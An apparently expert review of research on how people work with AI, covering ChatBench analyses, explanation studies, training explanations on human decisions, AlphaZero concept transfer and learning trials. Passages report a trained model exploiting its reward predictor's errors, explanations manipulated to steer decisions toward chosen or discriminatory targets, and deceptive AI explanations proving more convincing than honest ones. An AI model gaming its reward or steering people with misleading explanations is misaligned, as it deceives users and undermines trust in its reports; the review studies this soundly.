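Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people who work well with AI are better at inferring what it knows and what it needs to be told. Psychologists call the general skill of reasoning about what others know and want "theory of mind". Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this skill, such as telling the chatbot that they are a beginner in physics or pointing out a mistake in its reply.

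People whose messages were rated higher did better with AI, but the ratings didn't reliably predict how well they did alone. The difference between these two effects was 0.65 on the ability scale, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26 that barely excluded zero. Under some other reasonable statistical assumptions, the interval included zero. A narrower measure that ignored signs of rapport, such as greetings and thanks, gave a clearer difference of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57.

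The chatbot also gave better replies on questions where a person's messages scored above that person's usual score. A fixed trait, such as experience with chatbots, wouldn't explain that. But a clear and complete message may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the model knew. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this and don't claim to show causation.

The ratings are only moderately trustworthy. When 32 people rated a sample of 120 conversations, they agreed poorly with one another (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect). GPT-4.1's ratings agreed better with the raters' average (0.42).

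### What the data show about the two models

The gap between the models' letter-only scores (71% and 39%) narrowed when people used the models. Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but the intervals overlap, so it is unclear which model helped more.

The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In a 2025 version of the work, Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 29 and 23 points and reported that GPT-4o was significantly ahead.

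The letter-only scores exaggerate how much the gap narrowed. People in the study talked to models that could write out their working, so the free-text scores of 87% and 64% are a fairer comparison. By those scores, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone and got about 70% of the available gain, not the impossible 155% calculated earlier from the letter-only score. People with Llama still did better than either Llama or people alone.

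The gap would have narrowed even if the two models were equally good at communicating. Suppose people know the answers to 60% of the questions and always choose correctly when either they or the model is right. A better model can then help only with the other 40%, so a lead of 25 points in solo accuracy becomes a lead of 10. In Chang and colleagues' results, the average free-text gap across subjects was 25 points, and the gap in joint accuracy was 9 points in the direct condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. People don't choose perfectly, but the example shows that a narrower gap alone isn't evidence of a separate skill in the models.

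Riedl and Weidmann measured people's ability to collaborate with AI. Their evidence for this ability comes from comparing 667 people. They used only two models, which is too few to establish that models have a collaborative ability of their own.

### How to estimate a model's own contribution

The same equation could be used to look for one. Riedl and Weidmann split ability with AI into two parts:

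ability with AI = κᵢ + κₘ,

where κᵢ now stands for the person's part and κₘ for the contribution of model m. With only two models, this gives two values of κₘ. A larger study could estimate dozens, ideally by having each person use several models, so that differences between people don't look like differences between models. It could then also add a term for how well a particular person and model suit each other. ChatBench can't estimate that term because each person used only one model.

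A model's contribution would still depend partly on how often it is right. To test for a distinct capability, researchers could fit

κₘ = a + b × (solo ability of model m) + uₘ,

where a and b are constants and uₘ is the part of the model's contribution that its solo ability doesn't predict. If uₘ varied across models by more than measurement error could explain, some models would be better partners than their solo ability suggests. Clear explanations might be the reason, but so might a habit of asking for missing facts. Researchers would have to vary the explanations separately to find out.

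Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested a larger set of 13 models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, either unaided or with one of the models, and experts graded the work from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, models working alone improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 alone and about 4.35 with AI, whichever model they used. People using the strongest models therefore produced worse work than those models did alone. They did finish faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of progress.

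Quality with a person was thus unrelated to quality alone. This does not establish a distinct capability, which would require some models to be reliably better partners than others. Merali found no trend in joint quality with computing power, but did not estimate a separate contribution for each model, and the study probably had fewer than 40 people per model.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave each of 112 people one of three Llama assistants of different sizes to help answer questions about a 400-page flight manual. At every size, people with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone. But participants could also read the manual themselves, and no group worked without an assistant, so the study can't show how much the assistants contributed.

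A model might also be a good partner because it involves the person at the right times. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a maze in which a model chose each turn whether to move its own piece or have the person move theirs. Three models that solved nearly every maze alone usually had the person move first when the person's piece was closer to the exit, and almost never when it wasn't. A weaker model showed no such pattern. This fits the view that stronger models are also better partners, but the only human participants were four of the researchers.

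### Adopting the AI's answer

People can gain from AI simply by taking its answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' pilots, people changed from a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of those times the chatbot had given the new answer. They may have understood why it was right or just believed it.

Riedl and Weidmann argue that this doesn't explain all of the gains. They use "synergy" for gains from the person and the AI working together, including gains from skill in judging whose answer to trust. In one test, they look at questions the model couldn't solve alone, where it should have had no right answer for people to take. People still improved on those questions, by enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 69%, compared with 80% on questions the model could solve.

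This test has a serious weakness, because it uses the letter-only scores to decide what a model could solve. On elementary mathematics, Llama got 43% right when it could output only a letter and 88% when it could write out its working. So Llama could probably answer many of the questions the test counted as unsolved if it were in a conversation, and people could have taken those answers too.

Another test uses cases where either the person's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both. Someone who decided at random might keep 60% of her own right answers and take 40% of the model's, for a total of 100%. The actual total was 147%, so people seem to have had some sense of which answer to trust. However, this test also relies on the letter-only scores.

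A third analysis uses the free-text scores and is more convincing. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone, people with AI were 4.6 points more accurate than the better of the two, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1. This suggests a real but modest gain beyond choosing the better answer. It doesn't show that explanations caused the gain, because people saw the chatbot's answers and reasoning together.

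### One-way advice with explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did separate the AI's answer from its explanation. Participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, and couldn't talk to the AI. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a persuasive phrase. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

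The researchers deliberately used an AI about as accurate as people. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations helped people, but the AI alone did better still, so users would have done best by always accepting its answer.

People working with AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve.

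Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed these data and split the questions by whether the AI was right. The last two rows show the percentage-point change from people working alone.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change where the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
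| Change where the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

People with AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. They did better overall because they gained more on the questions the AI got right. Riedl and Weidmann also calculate that the advantage of people with AI over both people alone and the AI alone might not hold for other LSAT questions, since the study used only 20.

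They take the contrast with ChatBench as evidence that conversation lets people do more than accept or reject advice. That may be true, but the two datasets differ in their tasks, their AI systems and how they define a wrong AI. In the older study, everyone saw the wrong answer on those 23 questions. In ChatBench, a model that failed a question in the solo test could still get it right in conversation. On questions that GPT-4o almost never got right alone in free text, it gave the right answer in 49% of the conversations where the person ended up correct. A fairer test would use the same questions and model, and randomly assign people either to talk with the model or to read a single answer with an explanation.

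## Training explanations on the decisions people make

The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments did not measurably improve people's decisions, but nobody had trained them to do so. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write explanations that help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. With these explanations, people were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw only the text. With the other kinds of explanation tested, including those from a model trained to be right and a model trained to be liked, people were right at most about 55% of the time.

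This is good evidence that a model can be accurate, or write explanations people like, without helping them decide. It is less clear whether the new explanations gave people reasons they could weigh or simply led them to the right answer.

### Decision quality as a measure

OpenAI's prover-verifier game rewarded solutions that a small model found convincing. Shu and colleagues instead reward explanations that lead people to the right decision. Let x be a text, y its true author (human or AI), e an explanation and a the reader's decision. P(a | x, e) is the share of people who would make decision a after reading the text and the explanation, and U(a, y) is the value of that decision given the truth. The value of an explanation is

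V(x, e, y) = sum over decisions a of P(a | x, e) × U(a, y),

and training aims to make the average of V over many texts as large as possible.

The researchers set U to 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so V is the chance that a reader decides correctly. If 7 in 10 readers would name the author correctly with one explanation and 5 in 10 with another, V is 0.7 for the first explanation and 0.5 for the second. In medicine, U could be set lower for a missed disease than for an unnecessary test.

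Two members of the team had already argued for judging explanations this way. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define an explanation's practical value as the difference it makes to people's average score on a specific decision. They prove that an ideal reader, who already uses all the relevant information in a case, gains nothing from an explanation computed from that same case. Explanations can therefore help only because people overlook or misread some of that information, and in practice they often don't help even then. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

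### From people's decisions to a reward

Asking people to judge every explanation a model writes during training would take far too long. Shu and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict people's decisions and used its predictions as the reward:

1. They collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarized each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary.
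2. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 wrote explanations for 60% of the texts. Each was a short list of hints beginning "Look for", with no verdict on who wrote the text. The researchers kept two dissimilar explanations per text.
3. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about these texts, each with one of the explanations. After each decision, the site revealed the true author.
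4. The researchers trained five small neural networks to predict from a text and its explanation how likely a person was to answer "AI".
5. They then trained an open model, Qwen 3.6, on another 25% of the texts. It wrote eight explanations for each text, and training favored those that the predictor rated most likely to produce a right decision.

Qwen's input did not include the author of each text. To earn a high reward, Qwen had to infer the likely author and describe the text in a way that would lead people to the same conclusion.

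The reward was the logarithm of the predicted chance of a right decision, with small penalties for length and for drifting far from the original model. The logarithm puts more weight on explanations that mislead most readers. Raising the predicted chance from 20% to 30% adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds 0.13.

Given two explanations of the same text, the predictor identified the one that had worked better for people 64% of the time, and 72% of the time when people's accuracy with the two explanations differed by at least 25 percentage points. Some of the errors are due to noise, since only about four people had judged each text with each explanation.

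### The randomized test

The researchers held out the last 15% of the texts (678) for a test with 1,277 new participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions. The estimates below account for differences between participants and between texts.

| What people saw with the text | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
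| Explanations from untrained Qwen | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| The same, with examples of good and bad explanations in the prompt | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Explanations from Qwen trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Explanations from Qwen trained on its own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Explanations from Qwen trained on simulated decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
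| Explanations from Qwen trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The new method helped most with AI-written texts. The other explanations made people better at recognizing human writing but left their accuracy on AI writing below 50%, probably because these explanations tended to make every text sound human.

In one AI-written post, a student asks for help with building a computer processor and adds, "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me." The preference-trained model described such disclaimers as common in genuine student queries. The decision-trained model called the same sentence a carefully balanced disclaimer, which sounds more like AI. GPT-5.4 classified 81.4% of the decision-trained model's explanations of AI-written texts as pointing to an AI author, compared with fewer than 40% of any other model's.

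The groups ranged from 38 to 350 people, and the website did not run all seven conditions at the same time. Some of the differences could therefore reflect who happened to visit when. However, the lead over the nearest alternative is more than 8 points, with over 3,700 decisions in each of the two groups, so the visitors would have had to differ a good deal to explain it.

The predictor also overestimated how often people would be right with the new explanations, predicting 71.2% when the raw figure was 63.7%. Qwen had apparently learned to exploit some of the predictor's mistakes.

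Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They collected 11,615 decisions for training and then tested 480 people on 300 new speeches. People identified the party correctly 50.7% of the time with the speech alone, 51.2% with explanations from a prompted but untrained model, and 61.7% with explanations from the model trained using those decisions. The test confirms that the method works, but it doesn't show whether the method beats training models on their own accuracy or on preferences, because it did not include such models.

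### Accurate models and liked explanations

The model trained on its own accuracy is the most direct test of whether helping people is a distinct capability. It wrote an explanation, then a verdict, and was rewarded only if the verdict was right. Alone, it was right 85.6% of the time, but people who read its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time. The gain ratio is (54.7 − 50.2) / (85.6 − 50.2), or about 13%. People did 3.5 points better with its explanations than with the untrained model's, but that difference could be due to chance.

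The model's explanations often contradicted its own verdicts, and its reward did not encourage the two to agree. More than 60% of its explanations of AI-written texts suggested a human author. But if half the texts in its accuracy test were AI-written, it can have misjudged at most 29% of those. So for at least roughly three in ten AI-written texts, the model gave an explanation that suggested a human and then correctly answered "AI".

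One strength of the comparison is that all the models started from the same version of Qwen and differed mainly in their training. It shows that high solo accuracy isn't enough to help people, but not that the two abilities conflict, since Shu and colleagues don't report the decision-trained model's solo accuracy. That model must have been fairly good at recognizing AI writing to point people to the right answer so often.

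Telling the model to decide on an author first and then list the evidence for that verdict might also have removed much of the mismatch, without any human data. None of the conditions included this instruction.

For the preference-trained model, the researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations and rewarded Qwen for writing the kind that people chose. People preferred its explanations to those from the original three models 62.2% of the time, but their accuracy with its explanations was only 54.0%. When people had chosen between an explanation that pointed to the right author of an AI-written text and one that pointed to the wrong author, they had picked the right one just 50.8% of the time, and if people can't tell which explanation is right, training on their preferences can't make a model write better ones.

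Earlier experiments had found that people don't always do best with the explanations they prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. A simulated AI gave an answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or pictures of four similar meals. Of the 65 people who used both, 63% preferred the lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the pictures.

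In a test of simulatability, a separate group predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation and preferred the pictures. A researcher who had run only that test would have missed the difference in people's decisions and wrongly concluded that people also prefer pictures when they have a decision to make.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's explanations. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to wait 30 seconds, answer first or click to see them. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with the other designs. People without any AI found it 49% of the time.

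In these cases, people who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse. But average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the immediate and the demanding designs. The only difference in ratings was that people found the demanding designs more complex, so the evidence that they disliked what helped them is modest.

Sometimes the explanations people like best also help them most. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of the answers were right. People were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the answer and 72.5% when they also saw the model's explanation. They rated this explanation above the alternatives for clarity and understanding. On visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.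 Each condition had only 20 people, but the gain on the LSAT questions was large. Ratings seem to be an unreliable guide to usefulness, though higher-rated explanations don't seem to be consistently less useful.

### Simulated decisions in place of real ones

Shu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could have replaced the human volunteers. They gave it the same texts and untrained explanations, and it was right in 76.4% of 21,263 decisions, compared with 51.3% for people. The researchers suggest that Qwen already had enough information about AI writing to answer correctly whatever the explanation pointed to.

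A reader like that is a poor guide to which explanations help. The researchers trained a predictor on Qwen's decisions and used it to train another explaining model in the same way. People were right 55.2% of the time with its explanations, 8.6 percentage points less than with explanations from the model trained using people's decisions.

This test of a stand-in reader is more demanding than comparing its scores with people's, because it measures what is lost when the stand-in is used in training. But it covers only one stand-in, Qwen, and the prompt only asked whether the author was an AI or a human, without telling Qwen to answer as an untrained person would. A weaker model, or one trained to imitate people's mistakes, might have come closer. The predictor trained on real decisions is a stand-in of the second kind, and it worked because it had learned from people who were often wrong.

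### Informing a reader or steering her

Researchers distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by how it influences people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that in rational persuasion, evidence persuades only if it withstands the person's scrutiny. By that standard, an explanation informs a reader if she can weigh it and reject it when it is wrong, but steers her if it changes her decision whether or not the evidence is good.

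Shu and colleagues' reward depends only on the person's decision, so a misleading explanation that nudges someone towards the right answer receives the same reward as one that gives a sound reason. The reward also does not require the explanation to be faithful, because it does not take into account how the model identified the author. If someone replaced the true author in the formula with any other target, the same training would push people towards that target.

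Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that explanations can be manipulated to steer people's decisions. They studied explanations that score how much each feature of a case contributed to an AI's recommendation. They trained a program to predict how people respond to these scores, then started from random scores and adjusted them to push people towards chosen decisions. They never consulted the AI that the scores were supposed to explain.

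People's accuracy rose in three of four tasks when the target was a good estimate of the right answer. When the target was discriminatory, such as rating men's incomes as high and women's as low, their decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. Explanations can therefore improve decisions without truly describing any of the AI's reasoning, and readers may not notice that the description is false.

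Written explanations can mislead people too. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), some of the 1,192 participants read GPT-3 explanations of why true headlines were supposedly false and false ones true. These explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

Shu and colleagues withheld the model's verdict partly to avoid this kind of influence, reasoning that people tend to adopt a verdict once they see it. But when there are only two possible answers, a description can convey a verdict without stating it. Words such as "balanced" and "calibrated" suggest an AI author, and "awkward" suggests a human one.

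In their own data, people seem to have mostly followed these suggestions. In the initial decisions about AI-written texts, people followed the explanation 65.3% of the time when it correctly pointed to an AI author and 62.7% of the time when it wrongly pointed to a human, so they were right in only 37.3% of the latter cases. Readers who were weighing the evidence should have rejected the wrong explanations more often, although the texts that had wrong explanations may also have been harder to judge.

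This pattern could account for the whole improvement on AI-written texts. The decision-trained model's explanations pointed to an AI author for 81.4% of those texts and to a human for the other 18.6%. If people followed them at the earlier rates, they would be right 0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% of the time, or about 60%, which is close to the actual 60.8%. People may therefore have improved only because the explanations pointed to the correct author more often, without getting any better at judging the evidence.

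The method is defensible as a decision aid, because a good adviser points people towards the right answer and the hints quote phrases from the text, so a reader can see what they refer to. But a reader who can see that a disclaimer is balanced still can't tell whether balance is a sign of AI. If the aim is only to get the decision right, showing people the verdict may be simpler. Anyone who copied the verdicts of the model trained on its own accuracy would have been right about 86% of the time. The test had no condition in which people saw a verdict alone.

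The results do support Guo and colleagues against Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can also help people make better use of what they already have. In their reanalysis of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that had influenced an AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlights can't have shown anyone which words mattered, though they may have made people read more carefully. A gain in decision quality is therefore weak evidence that people learned from an explanation's content.

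Testing whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong answer is more informative. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict students' results or strangers' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Adding a neutral explanation to GPT-4o's prediction made people follow the prediction more often but did not make them more accurate. A follow-up analysis showed that reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, so the explanations seem to have steered people even though they weren't designed to persuade.

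The LSAT explanations did much better. When ChatGPT-5's answer was wrong, people found the right one 47.5% of the time with its explanation and 27.5% without. With the explanation, they also accepted more of its right answers. The task may explain the difference, because readers can check a logical argument against the question itself, while checking a claim about how AI models write requires some prior knowledge of the subject.

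If Shu and colleagues' hints had taught people what AI writing looks like, their accuracy should also have risen as they worked through more texts. It rose by an estimated one percentage point or so over 20 texts, which could be due to chance. But that estimate combines all seven conditions, so it could hide some learning among the people who saw the most useful explanations.

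## What people can do after the AI is gone

The people in Shu and colleagues' test may only have followed the hints. A test without the AI helps distinguish learning from following, because people can no longer copy the AI. If someone then does better than a comparable person who never used it, she must have learned something.

Scores with the AI are a poor substitute for testing people without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a board game with AI help and then without it. Those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower afterwards, with a correlation of −0.31. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for logic puzzles. People's speed with the AI overestimated their later speed alone by 0.22 correct items per minute, against an average of about 3.4. Among people who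 never asked for help, practice scores underestimated later speed by 0.15 because they were still improving.

### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, plays better than any human and writes no explanations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether top players could nevertheless learn new ideas from it. (They released a first version of the study in 2023.)

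AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for ideas in the network as follows:

1. They found positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas that separate the two versions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late.
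2. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones it had considered. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers. Let z⁺ₜ be that list at step t of the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ the list at the same step of a weaker one. The researchers looked for a set of weights v, mostly zeros, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step. They call v a concept. (If the idea is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)
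3. They collected other positions where the same weights separated the chosen continuation from a weaker one. These served as examples of the concept.
4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, to see whether another program could learn the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining.

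The last step tests statistically whether a concept is novel. A concept can pass this test and still resemble ideas players already know. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgment.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, again without help. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

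| Grandmaster | Before (phase 1) | After (phase 3) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's moves, and two of four new ones afterwards.

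Nobody told the players what the concepts were, or even which puzzles shared one. The method produces no written descriptions, so Schut and colleagues wrote the ones in their paper themselves, and they warned that these may not capture the full ideas. AlphaZero supplied the moves, but the researchers conveyed the concepts by choosing which positions to group together. The study is therefore a clear example of a system with very high solo ability and no ability to explain. It also suggests that people can learn from such a system if someone else does the teaching.

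### What a control group would have added

The grandmasters may have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players already look for unobvious ideas, so they should be harder to influence this way. That is plausible, but the players had missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so they had plenty of room to adjust their habits.

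A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker versions of AlphaZero they used as students. Students trained on examples of a concept improved more than those trained on random positions. The concept-trained students also improved more on random test positions, which suggests that part of the benefit was general even for the programs.

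Chance is a smaller worry. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did the same on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since the counts imply it should be at least 0.3, but the gain could still be as much as 2.7 times the corrected figure. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

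A missing control group can also make an AI look harmful. Trattner cites an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but their patients or workload may also have changed.

### A protocol for epistemic transfer

Trattner's fact-checking protocol, which he revised in September 2026, is designed to avoid these problems. He defines epistemic transfer as the effect of practising with an AI, compared with a specified alternative, on how well people later judge new claims without the AI. The protocol randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice.

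| Condition | What people do during practice |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict and explanation before making a judgment |
| Evidence first | See the evidence and make a judgment, then see the same verdict and explanation |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same time on an unrelated activity |

Everyone then takes the same test without AI, for example one to two weeks later. For practice condition c and comparison condition k, the epistemic transfer effect is

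ETE(c, k) = average later accuracy after c − average later accuracy after k.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that later accuracy is 70% after practice with the AI, 76% after active practice and 60% after the unrelated activity. The effect of practice with the AI is then +10 points compared with no practice (the unrelated activity) and −6 points compared with active practice. A company could truthfully report that its tool improves judgment by 10 points, and a critic, using results from the same users, could truthfully report that it lowers judgment by 6. Neither figure shows that anyone's skill fell below its starting level.

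The relevant comparison depends on what people would do without the AI. A school that already sets exercises should compare the AI with active practice. For someone who would never check claims unaided, comparing the AI with no practice is more useful.

Comparing the answer-first and evidence-first groups shows which interface leaves people better prepared, but not why. The evidence-first group makes an extra judgment and may also put in more effort and rely less on the AI's verdict.

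The protocol also measures how much the AI helps at the moment of use. Right after practice, people judge some new claims with the AI and some without it, in random order. The difference is the tool-removal cost:

TRC = average accuracy with the AI − average accuracy without it.

If people in the example score 88% with the AI and 70% without it, the cost is 18 points, but that doesn't mean they have become dependent on it or lost any skill.

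Trattner calls a result "verification on loan" when the AI clearly helps people while they have it but leaves their later accuracy equal to the comparison group's. A small study may miss a real difference, so failing to find one isn't enough to show equality. Researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within that range.

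### First data from the protocol

The protocol is still mainly a proposal, but Trattner summarizes a first study that used parts of it. The study randomly assigned 552 US adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources. They practised on ten health claims, and 474 of them returned after about eight days to judge 16 new ones, using cards with evidence but no AI.

The evidence-first group did slightly worse than the answer-first group. Its odds of a correct judgment were 0.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.002). If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65% of the time. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is inconclusive, but it does not support the idea that making people judge first helps them learn.

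The study also couldn't properly measure how much removing the AI reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell from 88.6% with the AI to 69.2% without it in the answer-first group, and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. But everyone judged the claims with the AI first and those without it last, so tiredness or practice could have affected the difference. The study had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned. And because the AI's verdicts were always correct, the study can't show whether people learned to catch a wrong one.

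### Practice with AI compared with practice alone

Several larger trials have compared practice with AI to practice without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments. In the second, 585 people were given 11 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5, which had the solutions, and the other worked alone. Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

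People given the AI earlier solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference was between about 1 and 12 points. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% for people given the AI earlier and 89% for those who had worked alone.

The first experiment found a much larger gap on fractions, 57% against 74%, but the control group left after exclusions was probably stronger from the start. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could reach that threshold by asking the AI, so only 6 of its 191 people were excluded, compared with 43 of the 163 who worked alone. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before practice, and the exclusion rates were about equal.

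Part of the gap may reflect less effort rather than less knowledge. Participants weren't paid for correct answers and could skip problems. In the second experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. Skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in either experiment.

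The way people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, and since the control group had also practised without help, the gap between them presumably reflects differences in the people themselves.

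An earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 high-school students, did vary the AI's behavior. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during mathematics practice than students who used a textbook and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group, whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers, did about as well on the exam as the textbook group.

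People in both trials learned less from practising with a readily available answer than from practising without one. Because the comparison groups also practised, the trials don't show that people would have been better off not practising at all. But even a very accurate AI can leave its users less capable than ordinary practice would. GPT-5 had the right answer to every problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so its mistakes can't explain why people who used it learned less.

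Studies differ on whether people learn less when they use AI. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a randomized study in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library scored lower on a later quiz. It also describes a study in which physics undergraduates who used an AI tutor designed for particular lessons scored higher on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class.

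### The same model with different kinds of help

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) kept the answer the same and varied the explanation for 400 adults who had failed to write a basic equation for the length of a fence. In one of three practice problems, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

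After each attempt, people received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same, plus two or three sentences about the person's own mistake
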